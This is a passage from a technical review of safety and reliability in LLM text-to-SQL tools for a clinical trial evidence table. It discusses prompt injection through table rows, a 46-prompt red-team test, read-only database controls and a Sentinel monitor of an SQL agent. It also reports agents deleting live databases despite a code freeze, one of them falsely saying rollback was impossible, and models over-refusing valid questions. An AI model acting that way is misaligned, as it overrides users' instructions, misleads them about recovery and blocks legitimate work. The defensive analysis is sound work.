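|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with the one-sided argument, but barely changed with the full trace. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so a gap of less than roughly 14 points could easily be chance. The safest reading is that traces made people more willing to accept correct answers, and that no format clearly helped them reject wrong ones. Showing arguments on both sides looks the most promising of the formats.

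Participants also misjudged many answers when they rated the full trace as helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar pattern with deliberately flawed reasoning. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and those with more trust noticed fewer errors.

Users of a trial tool are better placed than Palod and colleagues' participants to notice a wrong label, because they can open the row and check it. They don't have this advantage when a trial is missing, because there is no row to open.

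### Finding the faulty step

Roy Choudhury and colleagues argue that separating selection from derivation lets a reviewer tell which of the two failed. If KEYNOTE-604 has the wrong class, the reviewer can check the derivation rule, and if the trial is missing, they can check the selection conditions. This is useful because without a trace they would have to redo the whole analysis. But the reviewer must first suspect an error, and the user studies give little reason to think that a trace will prompt that suspicion.

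A message that the query ran successfully does not mean the answer is correct. All of FD-SCoPE's queries ran on the recorded-field questions, but only 58.9% returned an exact match. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) built an interface to a cancer biomarker database that shows the SQL, whether it ran and any error messages. When they let the model repair failed queries, the database errors disappeared but the number of incorrect results rose, because some failures that a user could have seen had become wrong answers that looked normal.

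Most clinicians can't read SQL, so showing them the query may not help them catch errors. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give this lack of SQL knowledge as a reason for building FD-NL2SQL, yet the tool relies on its users to check and correct SQL. A hospital could have an analyst read the queries, but this would bring back the wait that the tool was meant to avoid.

It is better to translate the query back into plain language. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes SQLsynth, which uses fixed templates to turn each part of a query into a sentence. It also links each sentence to the matching words in the question and part of the query. For the faulty trace, the explanation would be "Keep trials whose cancer type is Small Cell Lung", and the words "2018 or later" would have no link, so a user could see that the query was missing that condition.

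For this to work, the translation must come from the SQL query alone. FD-SCoPE already has a prompt that turns SQL into a question, which it uses to create new examples. That prompt also includes the original question, so the model could put "2018 or later" back into its translation and hide the error. FD-NL2SQL's version has the same flaw, which may explain some of the mismatched benchmark questions. Templates avoid this flaw, but SQLsynth also has a model rephrase the sentences, which could introduce new errors.

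The evidence that showing intermediate steps helps users is mixed. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a dialogue brought no significant gain over editing the SQL directly, although people without SQL skills found the step-by-step version more useful. They also describe a 30-person study in which users of SQLucid, which highlights how the question corresponds to the query, completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older tools. Linking the question to the query therefore seems worth testing with clinicians, using traces that contain planted errors.

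### What an audit log must hold

A trace is also useful long after the user has read the answer. If a guideline panel relies on a list of trials, someone may need to reconstruct it a year later. An audit log should hold:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question exactly as typed | A single typing error can change the result |
| Model version and serving software | A provider may update or withdraw the model |
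| Full prompts and settings | Instructions, temperature and thinking mode all affect the output |
| A saved copy of the table, or a version number that leads to one | A living table gains and corrects records |
| The stored examples and programs at that time | They change as experts approve and correct answers |
| The query, any program, and the final rows and values | They allow a rerun without the model |

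FD-SCoPE saves each model response with the model's name, the complete prompt, the settings and the required output format. It also saves each run's configuration. Roy Choudhury and colleagues do not list a table version as part of this trace. Their experiments did not need one because they used a single fixed table, but a living review would.

A tool's log needs to include the text of any stored program that ran. Logging the prompts is not enough, because stored programs run outside the model. After FD-SCoPE learned from corrections to 299 questions, its F1 on 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which restrict a tumor's blood supply, fell from 100% to 5.9%. It had reused a rule meant for a similar kind of question. The model and the table were the same as before, so logging only those two could not explain why the answers changed.

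Anyone with the query, the program and a copy of the table can reproduce an answer, even if the model no longer exists. One exception is a query that keeps only the first few rows without sorting the results first, since the database may return different rows next time. FD-NL2SQL flags such queries.

Values that the model derived row by row are harder to reproduce. The FD-SCoPE researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness, but a change in software or hardware can still alter a model's output. They ran each system only once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary. For these values, the log has to keep the labels themselves, because running the model again may give different ones.

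## Restricting execution to read-only operations

Someone can rerun a logged query only if the evidence table behind it is intact. A tool that answers questions never needs to change that table, so its designers can remove its write access with almost no drawback.

### What write access could do

SQL is a language for writing data as well as reading it. SELECT reads records, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. A model that can write a SELECT statement can just as easily write this:

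```
UPDATE clinical_trials
SET "Class of ICI" = 'PD1'
WHERE "Name of ICI" = 'Durvalumab';
```

If the tool ran this command, every durvalumab trial would have the wrong target class for all users and all later questions. A user who opened the row to check an answer would find the same wrong class there, so grounding answers in the table would not reveal the error. Deleting the whole table would probably do less lasting harm, because someone would notice immediately and restore a backup. Deleting only CASPIAN would leave an omission that nobody could find by comparing answers with the table.

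In July 2025, an AI agent with write access deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was testing the agent, made by the software company Replit, during a code freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible".

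The freeze apparently failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had the permissions needed to ignore it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. A team with a living evidence table could similarly give the tool a copy to query while curators edit the original. Each copy would also provide a fixed version to reference in the audit log, but the team would have to make a new copy after every update.

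### Six layers of control

A tool can put several controls between a question and the table:

| Layer | What it should stop | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope check | Requests the tool should not handle | The wording of the question |
| Single SELECT or WITH statement | Commands that write | The text of the query, or the database's own analysis |
| Allowed tables and columns | Invented fields and off-limits data | The text of the query, or the database's own analysis |
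| Read-only connection or account | Any write that gets past the other checks | The database |
| Time and row limits | Queries that tie up the server | The database or the tool |
| Sandbox | Harmful generated programs | The environment that runs the program |

The difference in the last column matters because a check that interprets text can misread it, while a missing permission blocks the operation however someone words the request.

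### Checks that interpret text

FD-SCoPE's scope check uses pattern rules to decline requests to change data, instructions to ignore the tool's rules, requests for clinical advice and requests for data on individual patients. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they match only the wordings their author thought of, and they can block harmless questions. For example, a rule that rejects the word "drop", an SQL command for deleting a table, would block a question about trials that dropped a treatment arm.

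The scope check also screens only the question, but FD-SCoPE's planner receives up to eight table rows as well. If a free-text field in those rows contained a sentence that looked like an instruction, it would reach the model unscreened. This is a form of prompt injection, the use of text meant to override a model's instructions. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues) lists a poisoned trial abstract among the threats to clinical AI agents. The risk seems small for a table of 159 records that researchers curated by hand. It would be larger for a registry, where thousands of sponsors write their own entries.

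FD-NL2SQL, built by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, reduces the model's output to a single SQL statement that starts with SELECT or WITH (WITH names an intermediate result for the query to use). Allowing only one statement prevents a destructive statement from running after a harmless one. In their evaluation, they also logged a flag when the output contained several statements or was not read-only.

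Checking a query with the database itself is safer than judging it by its text, because a text checker would have to interpret SQL as accurately as the database does. Before running a statement, SQLite, the engine behind both FD-NL2SQL and FD-SCoPE, can compile it and report whether it might change the database file. This check is conservative, since SQLite does not class an UPDATE as read-only even when it would match no records.

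Both tools also check the query against the schema. FD-NL2SQL checks that the columns exist and that any tables can be joined, and FD-SCoPE allows access only to the evidence table. Of the six layers, this one most directly catches hallucinations, such as a column name the model invented.

SQLite may not reject a query that contains an invented column name. FD-SCoPE instructs its model to put column names in double quotes, and SQLite, in its usual configuration, treats a double-quoted name that matches no column as ordinary text. A query with a misspelled column name can therefore run without an error and return nothing.

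A schema check also can't detect when a query uses a column that exists but is wrong for the question. For example, a query that reads patients' PD-L1 eligibility instead of the drug's target will pass.

### Limits that the database enforces

SQLite supports an authorizer, a function that allows or blocks each action while SQLite compiles a statement. It is off by default, but a developer can set one up to block everything except SELECT. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* recommends using an authorizer for SQL from untrusted sources. That should include SQL from a language model, because nobody reviews it before it runs.

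An authorizer can also hide individual columns, such as reviewers' private notes. It can either reject any statement that reads the column, which produces an error, or let the statement run with an empty value in place of each entry. The second option is risky for an evidence table. If the query filters on the hidden column, the empty values will not match, and the user will get an incomplete or empty list with no warning.

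A stronger protection is to open the whole database as read-only, which SQLite supports through a connection setting. Another setting, query_only, blocks changes on a connection that is already open. In *queryonly.test*, one of SQLite's own tests, attempts to insert and delete records while this setting is on fail with the message "attempt to write a readonly database".

SQLite has no user accounts, but larger database servers do. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* command assigns separate rights to read, add, change and delete data. An administrator can therefore limit the tool's account to reading particular tables or columns.

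PostgreSQL also has read-only transactions, but transactions allow writing by default. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks commands that change permanent tables, create or remove tables, or alter access rights. It still allows changes to temporary tables, and an older version of the PostgreSQL manual notes that it "does not prevent all writes to disk". That exception matters little here because the evidence table is permanent. But read-only settings and text filters can sometimes be bypassed, so the tool's account should also lack permission to write.

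These limits cover only commands that go through the database. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call, which the cloud provider allowed, wiped both the database and its backups. A read-only database connection would not protect against such a call. The tool should have no credentials for the hosting service, and the team should keep backups where the tool's credentials don't work.

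### Time and row limits

A read-only query can still use up a server's time or memory. If a model writes a join incorrectly, the query may pair each record with every record, including itself. That produces a trivial 25,281 pairs (159 × 159) in IOTOX, but about 2.7 trillion in a database with 1.66 million trial records.

*Best way to enforce a query time limit?* (Willison, 2022) describes a one-second query limit in Datasette, software that lets people run their own queries on a read-only SQLite database. SQLite also supports lower resource limits for databases that untrusted sources control, and PostgreSQL can be set to cancel statements after a chosen time.

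FD-NL2SQL has a timeout, but Roy Choudhury and colleagues give no time or row limit for FD-SCoPE's own queries, though they set a 60-second limit for the code agent they compared it with. Having no limit is unlikely to matter with 159 records, but it would with a registry.

Row limits and time limits can both cause omissions if the tool handles them badly. If 143 trials match and the tool stops at 100, the user gets a list that looks complete but is missing 43 trials. The tool should count all the matches and show that number beside the list. If a query runs out of time, the tool should return an error rather than a partial answer.

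### Programs that run outside the database

The database's permissions do not restrict what a Python program does elsewhere on the computer, so FD-SCoPE needs its sandbox, which prevents derivation programs from importing software or opening files.

The prompts also list the operations a program may use and limit programs learned from corrections to 1,500 characters. The model might not follow these instructions, so the sandbox has to enforce the rules.

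Even a short program can run for a very long time. The permitted operations include regular expressions, which search for patterns in text, and some regular expressions become extremely slow on certain inputs. The code agent ran in a separate process, so the computer could stop it after 60 seconds without stopping the whole tool. It would make sense to run FD-SCoPE's programs the same way.

### The 46-prompt test

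Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested FD-SCoPE's protections with 36 prompts outside its intended use and 10 valid questions as controls. They ran all 46 with the scope check on and again with it off:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Scope check on | Scope check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to change the table | 12 | 12 declined | 12 answered |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 declined | 9 answered |
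| Request for clinical advice | 8 | 8 declined | 8 answered |
| Request for patient-level data | 6 | 6 declined | 6 answered |
| Valid question | 10 | 10 answered | 10 answered |

"Answered" means FD-SCoPE responded with a read-only query. No data-changing statement ran in either condition, and the table file was byte-identical before and after.

The perfect score for the scope check is weak evidence. The researchers wrote the prompts alongside the check, and they describe the result as a functional check, not an estimate of real-world safety. The sample is also small. Even if the prompts had been chosen at random, a check that missed one bad request in 20 would decline all 36 bad requests about 16% of the time (0.95³⁶). One that wrongly declined a tenth of valid questions would answer all 10 controls about 35% of the time.

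The results with the scope check off barely test the query guard, the part of FD-SCoPE that inspects each query before it runs. The model is instructed to write one read-only SELECT statement, and it evidently did so even when the user asked it to change data. Of the 36 out-of-scope prompts, 35 led to a read-only query, so the guard had nothing to block. The system neither declined nor answered the remaining prompt, an injection attempt, and the paper does not explain why.

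The unchanged file doesn't show that the guard blocks write commands either, because the database was itself read-only and would have stayed the same even if the guard had let one through. A more informative test would send write commands straight to the guard, with a disposable, writable copy of the table behind it. The software's 21 automated tests cover SQL safety and the sandbox, and all passed, but the paper does not list the commands used in them.

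The tool's responses to the 12 requests for changes could also mislead users. A user who asks it to remove CA184-156 and gets back a list of the other small cell lung trials could easily believe the deletion worked. The tool should state that it cannot change the table.

With the scope check off, FD-SCoPE answered all 14 requests for clinical advice or patient-level data, because read-only execution permits looking up trials. If someone asks whether a patient should receive atezolizumab, returning a list of atezolizumab trials changes no data, but the user could take it as a recommendation. Database permissions cannot recognize a request for advice, so the tool needs a check that interprets the question.

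### Risks that remain when the table is read-only

Read-only execution mainly protects the records that other safety measures depend on. Generated queries cannot alter the table, so a user who checks an answer against it is checking against what the curators entered. The restriction does almost nothing to make answers more accurate, because a read-only query can still be wrong, for example by omitting a necessary condition on the year.

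Read-only access also does not keep data confidential, because a tool that can read data can disclose it. The risk is low with IOTOX, which describes published trials, but a hospital might connect a similar tool to patient records. Zheng and colleagues point out that a series of steps can combine data in a way that policy forbids, even if each step is allowed. For example, a user could narrow a count of patients by age, diagnosis and hospital until only one person is left. The simplest protection is to keep patient records out of any database the tool can read.

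The tool's logs also need protection, because a stored prompt may describe a patient. The designers of a hospital tool would have to restrict access to the logs and decide when to delete them.

The tool's own stores of examples and programs remain writable because the tool learns by adding to them. FD-NL2SQL also creates variants of each approved query and adds any that return at least one record to its example bank without another approval. FD-SCoPE likewise stores a new derivation program once it passes the automatic test.

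A bad example or rule can affect later answers even if the evidence table doesn't change. Designers could limit permissions here too, by letting the part of the tool that answers questions read the stores of examples and rules but not write to them. New entries would wait in a separate queue until an expert approved them.

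## Measuring confidence and declining to answer

Users can't judge how likely an answer is to be right from any of the measures described so far, because wrong answers also come with citations and traces. FD-SCoPE got every row right for 67.0% of the derived-attribute questions, but users can't tell from this figure which of the answers contain errors.

A tool could give each answer a confidence score and decline to answer when the score is too low. Roy Choudhury and colleagues name this approach, called calibrated abstention, as a priority for future work on FD-SCoPE, so evidence on how well it works comes from other systems.

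### What a confidence score has to do

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be correct. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. Suppose a tool gives 60 answers a score of 90% and gets 80% of them right. It gives another 40 answers a score of 60% and gets 40% of them right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 14 points (0.14), which is called the expected calibration error.

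A useful confidence score has to be calibrated and also separate right answers from wrong ones. If FD-SCoPE gave every derived-attribute answer a score of 67%, it would be perfectly calibrated on that benchmark, but the score would not help anyone choose which answers to check. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

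Coverage is the share of questions that the tool answers. Declining more questions lowers coverage and should raise the accuracy of the remaining answers, so the accuracy of a tool that can decline is hard to interpret without its coverage.

What the tool should do also depends on why its answer would be wrong. A question is unanswerable if no query on the table could answer it, as with questions about individual patients in IOTOX, and the tool should then tell the user that the table lacks the information. If the question is answerable but the tool wrote a bad query, a person or a better query could still find the answer. An ambiguous question becomes answerable once the user clarifies it, so the tool should ask what they meant.

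### The confidence scores in FD-NL2SQL

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report a confidence score for FD-NL2SQL based on the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the SQL it wrote. These are the averages for two models, with results for simpler prompts for comparison:

| Model | Prompting method | Confidence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | FD-NL2SQL | 66.30 | 40.93% |
| Qwen3 | Zero-shot | 39.01 | 26.90% |
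| Qwen3 | Chain of thought | 0.00 | 21.65% |
| Gemma 3 | FD-NL2SQL | 70.48 | 32.60% |
| Gemma 3 | Few-shot | 53.16 | 30.85% |
| Gemma 3 | Zero-shot | 65.69 | 29.48% |

FD-NL2SQL's confidence score is 25 points higher than its exact match with Qwen3 and 38 points higher with Gemma 3, but these gaps don't measure overconfidence because the two scales are different. Exact match is the share of questions with the right result, while the confidence score reflects the probability the model assigned to its own text. A correct query can be written in several ways, so each version may have a low probability. The score also covers only what the model wrote, so it can be high for `"Cancer type" = 'Small Cell Lung'` even if the model left out the condition on the year.

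The table still gives reasons to doubt the confidence score. Within FD-NL2SQL, Gemma 3 was more confident than Qwen3 but less accurate. With chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3's confidence was zero even though more than a fifth of its answers were right, so the score seems to depend partly on how the model formats its output. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also average confidence with two accuracy measures to get an overall score, so higher confidence raises a model's overall score even when its answers are wrong.

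The paper suggests using the score for triage, so that a low-confidence query might need the user's confirmation. It does not report whether low-scoring queries were wrong more often, which could be checked by comparing exact matches in the lowest and highest quarters of scores. The method is also unavailable for some models because not every provider gives access to token probabilities, so the paper's table has no confidence scores for GPT-5 nano or GPT-5 mini.

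Token probabilities predict correctness fairly well on medical exams. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from US licensing exams. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. This result may not carry over to queries, which have dozens of tokens, because each exam answer was a single letter.

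The evidence from clinical databases is less encouraging. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a related signal, the average uncertainty across tokens, with GPT-4o-mini. This signal detected unanswerable questions very well (0.947) but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (0.565). FD-NL2SQL's score may also be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

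### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it as a number. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models with 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate (88.6%) and about as well calibrated (0.060). Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its calibration error was 0.094 because it was overconfident.

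These errors look small partly because the questions were easy for the models. A model that always reports 97% confidence and is right 91% of the time has an error of only 0.06, but its score does not show which answers are wrong. The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports similar variation between specialties and types of question across ten models, so a hospital should not assume that a general calibration figure applies to oncology trials.

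Stated confidence does much worse on tables. In Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, five models answered questions about Wikipedia tables and rated their own answers. Voss also gave the models each table in four formats, such as HTML and CSV, and used the share of matching answers as a second confidence score:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement between formats |
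|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Three of the five models were barely better than chance at rating their own answers. Agreement between answers in different formats was a more reliable sign of correctness. When all four answers matched, they were right more than 85% of the time, and when fewer than three matched, accuracy fell below 40%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rate themselves better, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

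### Asking the model several times

A tool can also ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, and check how much the answers vary. *Calibrated?* (2026) describes one version of this, semantic entropy, as the most consistently calibrated method in clinical question answering. The researchers drew ten answers to each four-option question and measured their spread. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, while an eight-to-two split between two options gives about 0.64.

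Agreement between repeated runs can show that a model is unstable, but it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If a model always reads the column for patients' PD-L1 levels instead of the one for the drug's target class, ten runs will agree on the wrong answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports this kind of failure. Confidence based on agreement was too high even for the best models tested, which included o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

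Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting patients over 18 with eczema, where "over 18" could mean their age now or at diagnosis. Their method, CLUES, has a model write several interpretations of the question, then several answers to each. If the interpretations differ, the tool should ask the user what they meant. If the answers to a single interpretation differ, someone should review the query.

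On clinical database questions, the 25% of questions that scored high on both kinds of variation contained 51% of the errors. An error was about three times as likely there as in the rest, but a reviewer who checked only those questions would miss nearly half of all errors. The instability score's performance also depends on the model. On general-knowledge questions with several valid readings, its AUROC with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.53 on one set and 0.50 on another, where 0.5 is chance level.

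It would make sense for a trial tool to run the same query several times and compare the rows returned. If trial CA184-156 appeared in four runs out of ten but not in the final answer, the tool could flag it as a possible omission. This is one of the few ways to reveal a missing trial, although it would fail if every run dropped the same trial. FD-SCoPE ran each question only once, so its results can't show how often this would help.

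### Questions that the tool should not answer

Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 questions that a cancer biomarker database could not answer as asked, ten in each of eight categories, to test whether their Query Carefully system would detect them. The system's model, Llama 3.3 70B, could reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL.

Written rules on when to decline caught only 37% of the questions. Adding examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to about 80%, but the results varied by category:

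| Type of question | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a column that does not exist | The 3D structure of a protein | Nearly all |
| Needs knowledge from outside the database | Biomarkers in Nobel Prize research | Nearly all |
| Needs a value that does not exist | Genes in "Martian cancer tissues" | 50% |
| Could refer to several columns | "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" | 30% |

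Each category had only ten questions, so a rate of 30% represents three questions and the exact rates are uncertain. The overall figure is probably also too high, because the system took its unanswerable examples from the same set of 80 as the question being judged. It picked the examples most similar to that question and left out only the question itself, so the model often received examples very similar to the question it had to judge.

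The result for missing values was weak because the model was given the column names but not the stored values, so it had no information about which tissues the database covered. FD-SCoPE already catalogues every stored value and could use the catalogue to decide when to decline. If a drug is absent from the catalogue, the tool could display "this table has no trials of that drug", which is clearer than an empty result. *Never the Number* (2026) similarly recommends that systems whose answers people treat as fact decide whether to answer based on whether they can ground the question in the data, not on a confidence score.

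In Query Carefully, the repair loop turned some visible errors into wrong results that looked normal. This works against abstention, because a user who sees an error at least knows that there is no answer.

### Whether newer models notice flawed questions

Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The best evidence on newer models comes from *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 of them on general databases. The researchers made a flawed version of each of 1,800 ordinary questions, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a necessary detail. The models received the questions with no warning, with a note that the question might contain errors, or with a statement that it was flawed. The researchers also used that last statement with the valid questions, where it was false.

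| Model | Flaws noticed, no warning | Flaws noticed, "may contain errors" | Valid questions answered, "may contain errors" | Flaws noticed, told of a flaw | Valid questions answered, told of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 94.1% |
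| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 96.8% | 0.4% |

Without a warning, even the best model missed half of the flaws. In most of the failures that Lin and colleagues analyzed, the model had filled the gap with its own assumption without saying so. The mild warning helped every model in the table and had almost no downside for Gemini, so it seems worth adding to a trial tool's prompt. The stronger statement made some models refuse nearly everything. Qwen3.5-397B answered only 0.4% of the questions labeled valid. A few of the refused questions may have been unclear, but that can't explain a rate this low.

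Ambiguity was still the hardest problem. With the mild warning, the models noticed 97% of contradictions within a question but only 24% of ambiguous references and 19% of unclear requests. Clinicians are much more likely to be vague than to contradict themselves. Ambiguity was also a problem on a trial table, where FD-SCoPE scored zero on the vague endpoint-role questions.

A separate check can catch more of these questions, at a price. Lee, Chay and Choi (2025), in *SCARE*, built 4,200 test cases on hospital databases, each with a question and a query that another model had written for it. The checking model had to keep the query, correct it, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable. The results for GPT-5 mini were:

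| Method | Correct queries kept | Wrong queries corrected | Ambiguous questions caught | Unanswerable questions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole task | 95.7% | 62.6% | 44.3% | 64.6% |
| Question check first, then query check | 82.4% | 55.1% | 73.7% | 88.4% |
| Question check as advice, with repeated self-review | 93.2% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 89.0% |

When the model could not override the question check, the check blocked many good questions. The last method, which allowed the model to override it, kept most of the benefit and lost few correct queries, but it still missed about three in ten ambiguous questions. Lee and colleagues deliberately gave each type of case equal weight, so half of the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable. Wrongly blocking good questions would matter more in a hospital where most questions are good.

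### When an answer is worth delivering

Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves open how low it must be before the tool declines. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The Reliability Score makes this explicit with a penalty, λ, which is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels out:

| What the tool does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers an answerable question correctly | +1 |
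| Declines an unanswerable question | +1 |
| Declines an answerable question | 0 |
| Answers wrongly, or answers an unanswerable question | −λ |

The tool's score is its average over all questions. Suppose a question is answerable and the tool's answer has a probability p of being right. Declining earns 0 points, so the tool should answer only if it can expect at least 0:

```
p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) ≥ 0
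p × (1 + λ) ≥ λ
p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)
```

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked on for character recognition. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 80% when λ is 4, and 90% when λ is 9. It is slightly higher if the question might be unanswerable, because declining could then earn a point.

Suppose a tool has 100 answers to answerable questions and its scores are calibrated. It gives 40 answers a score of 95%, 40 a score of 70% and 20 a score of 30%. On average, 38, 28 and 6 of them are right:

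| Answers delivered | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 72 | 28 | +0.44 | −1.80 |
| The 80 with scores of 70% or 95% | 66 | 14 | +0.52 | −0.60 |
| The 40 with a score of 95% | 38 | 2 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tool should deliver 80 answers at λ = 1 but only 40 at λ = 9. If it had no confidence scores and had to deliver either every answer or none, delivering none would be better at λ = 9.

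The same arithmetic applies to FD-SCoPE. Its derived-attribute answers are fully correct 67% of the time, but there is no way to tell which ones are. Delivering all of them is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does no more harm than about two right answers do good (0.67 ÷ 0.33). That condition may hold for a first look at a field, but not for a guideline panel.

Nobody has measured λ for evidence review, and one value can't cover every case. The Reliability Score gives the same score to a list missing one of 40 trials as to a list of entirely wrong trials. It also doesn't penalize declining to answer, although the user then has to wait for an analyst.

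### Sentinel

Song and colleagues applied Chow's rule in Sentinel, which monitors an agent that writes SQL over several steps. Sentinel uses two small text classifiers, separate from the agent's model, that read the agent's reasoning, queries and results. One estimates whether the question can be answered, and the other whether the answer will be correct. Sentinel can refuse a question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway, or withhold the final answer.

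The researchers had to calibrate the confidence estimates before using them. For one agent, 44% of answers had raw scores above 0.9, but only 71% of those were right. They used a separate set of questions to map raw scores to actual success rates, which reduced the calibration error on new questions from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

They then tested Sentinel on 2,101 questions about intensive-care records. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five agents:

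| | Without Sentinel | With Sentinel | Refusing every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at λ = 1 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| Score at λ = 4 | −1.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Score at λ = 9 | −3.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Coverage at λ = 1 | 84% | 55% | 0% |
| Accuracy of delivered answers at λ = 1 | 54% | 69% | None delivered |

At λ = 1, wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 39 to 17, while right answers fell from about 45 to 38. That is a good trade, although nearly a third of the delivered answers were still wrong. At λ = 9, Sentinel withheld almost everything, because only three questions in the test had an estimated chance above 90% of being answered correctly. Refusing is the correct decision for such an unreliable agent, but a hospital would be about as well off with neither the agent nor Sentinel.

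The size of the gain depends on how answers are graded. Another model judged whether answers were equivalent to the correct one, and in an audit of difficult cases it matched the human raters only 74% of the time. With exact-match grading instead, the accuracy of delivered answers fell from 69% to 52%, and Sentinel's advantage at λ = 1 over refusing everything shrank from 0.21 points to 0.03.

All five agents use models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models would probably answer more of the questions correctly, but Sentinel would not necessarily work better with them. Its AUROC for correctness was about 0.92 for the two least accurate agents, whose failures left obvious signs such as error messages, but 0.76 for GPT-4o. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may weaken as agents improve and their failures leave fewer such signs. This is already a problem with FD-SCoPE, whose queries on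 the recorded-field questions all ran without an error. PremiseSQL covers newer models, but it tests whether they notice flawed questions, not whether a monitor can catch their wrong answers to sound ones.

### Guaranteed error rates

Some researchers go further and promise a maximum error rate, using a method called conformal risk control. The method uses a sample of questions with known answers to set the confidence threshold. If future questions resemble the sample, the average share of questions that get a wrong answer will stay below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

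The guarantee depends on correct labels for the sample. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual automatic check, which counts a query as correct if it returns the expected rows from one database. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the error rates under a nominal 10% limit were 20.0% and 17.2%, partly because the automatic check can accept a query with the wrong meaning that returns the expected rows by chance.

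A wrong query could easily return the right rows in a table of 159 records. If every small cell lung trial in the table were phase 3, a query that omitted the phase condition would still count as correct. It would start giving wrong answers as soon as curators added a phase 2 small cell lung trial. Similarly, setting a threshold with FD-SCoPE's recorded-field questions would build any mismatches between questions and answer keys into the guarantee. A safer sample would be real questions from clinicians with expert-checked answers, and the team would have to repeat the calibration as the table and the model changed.

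### How to decline

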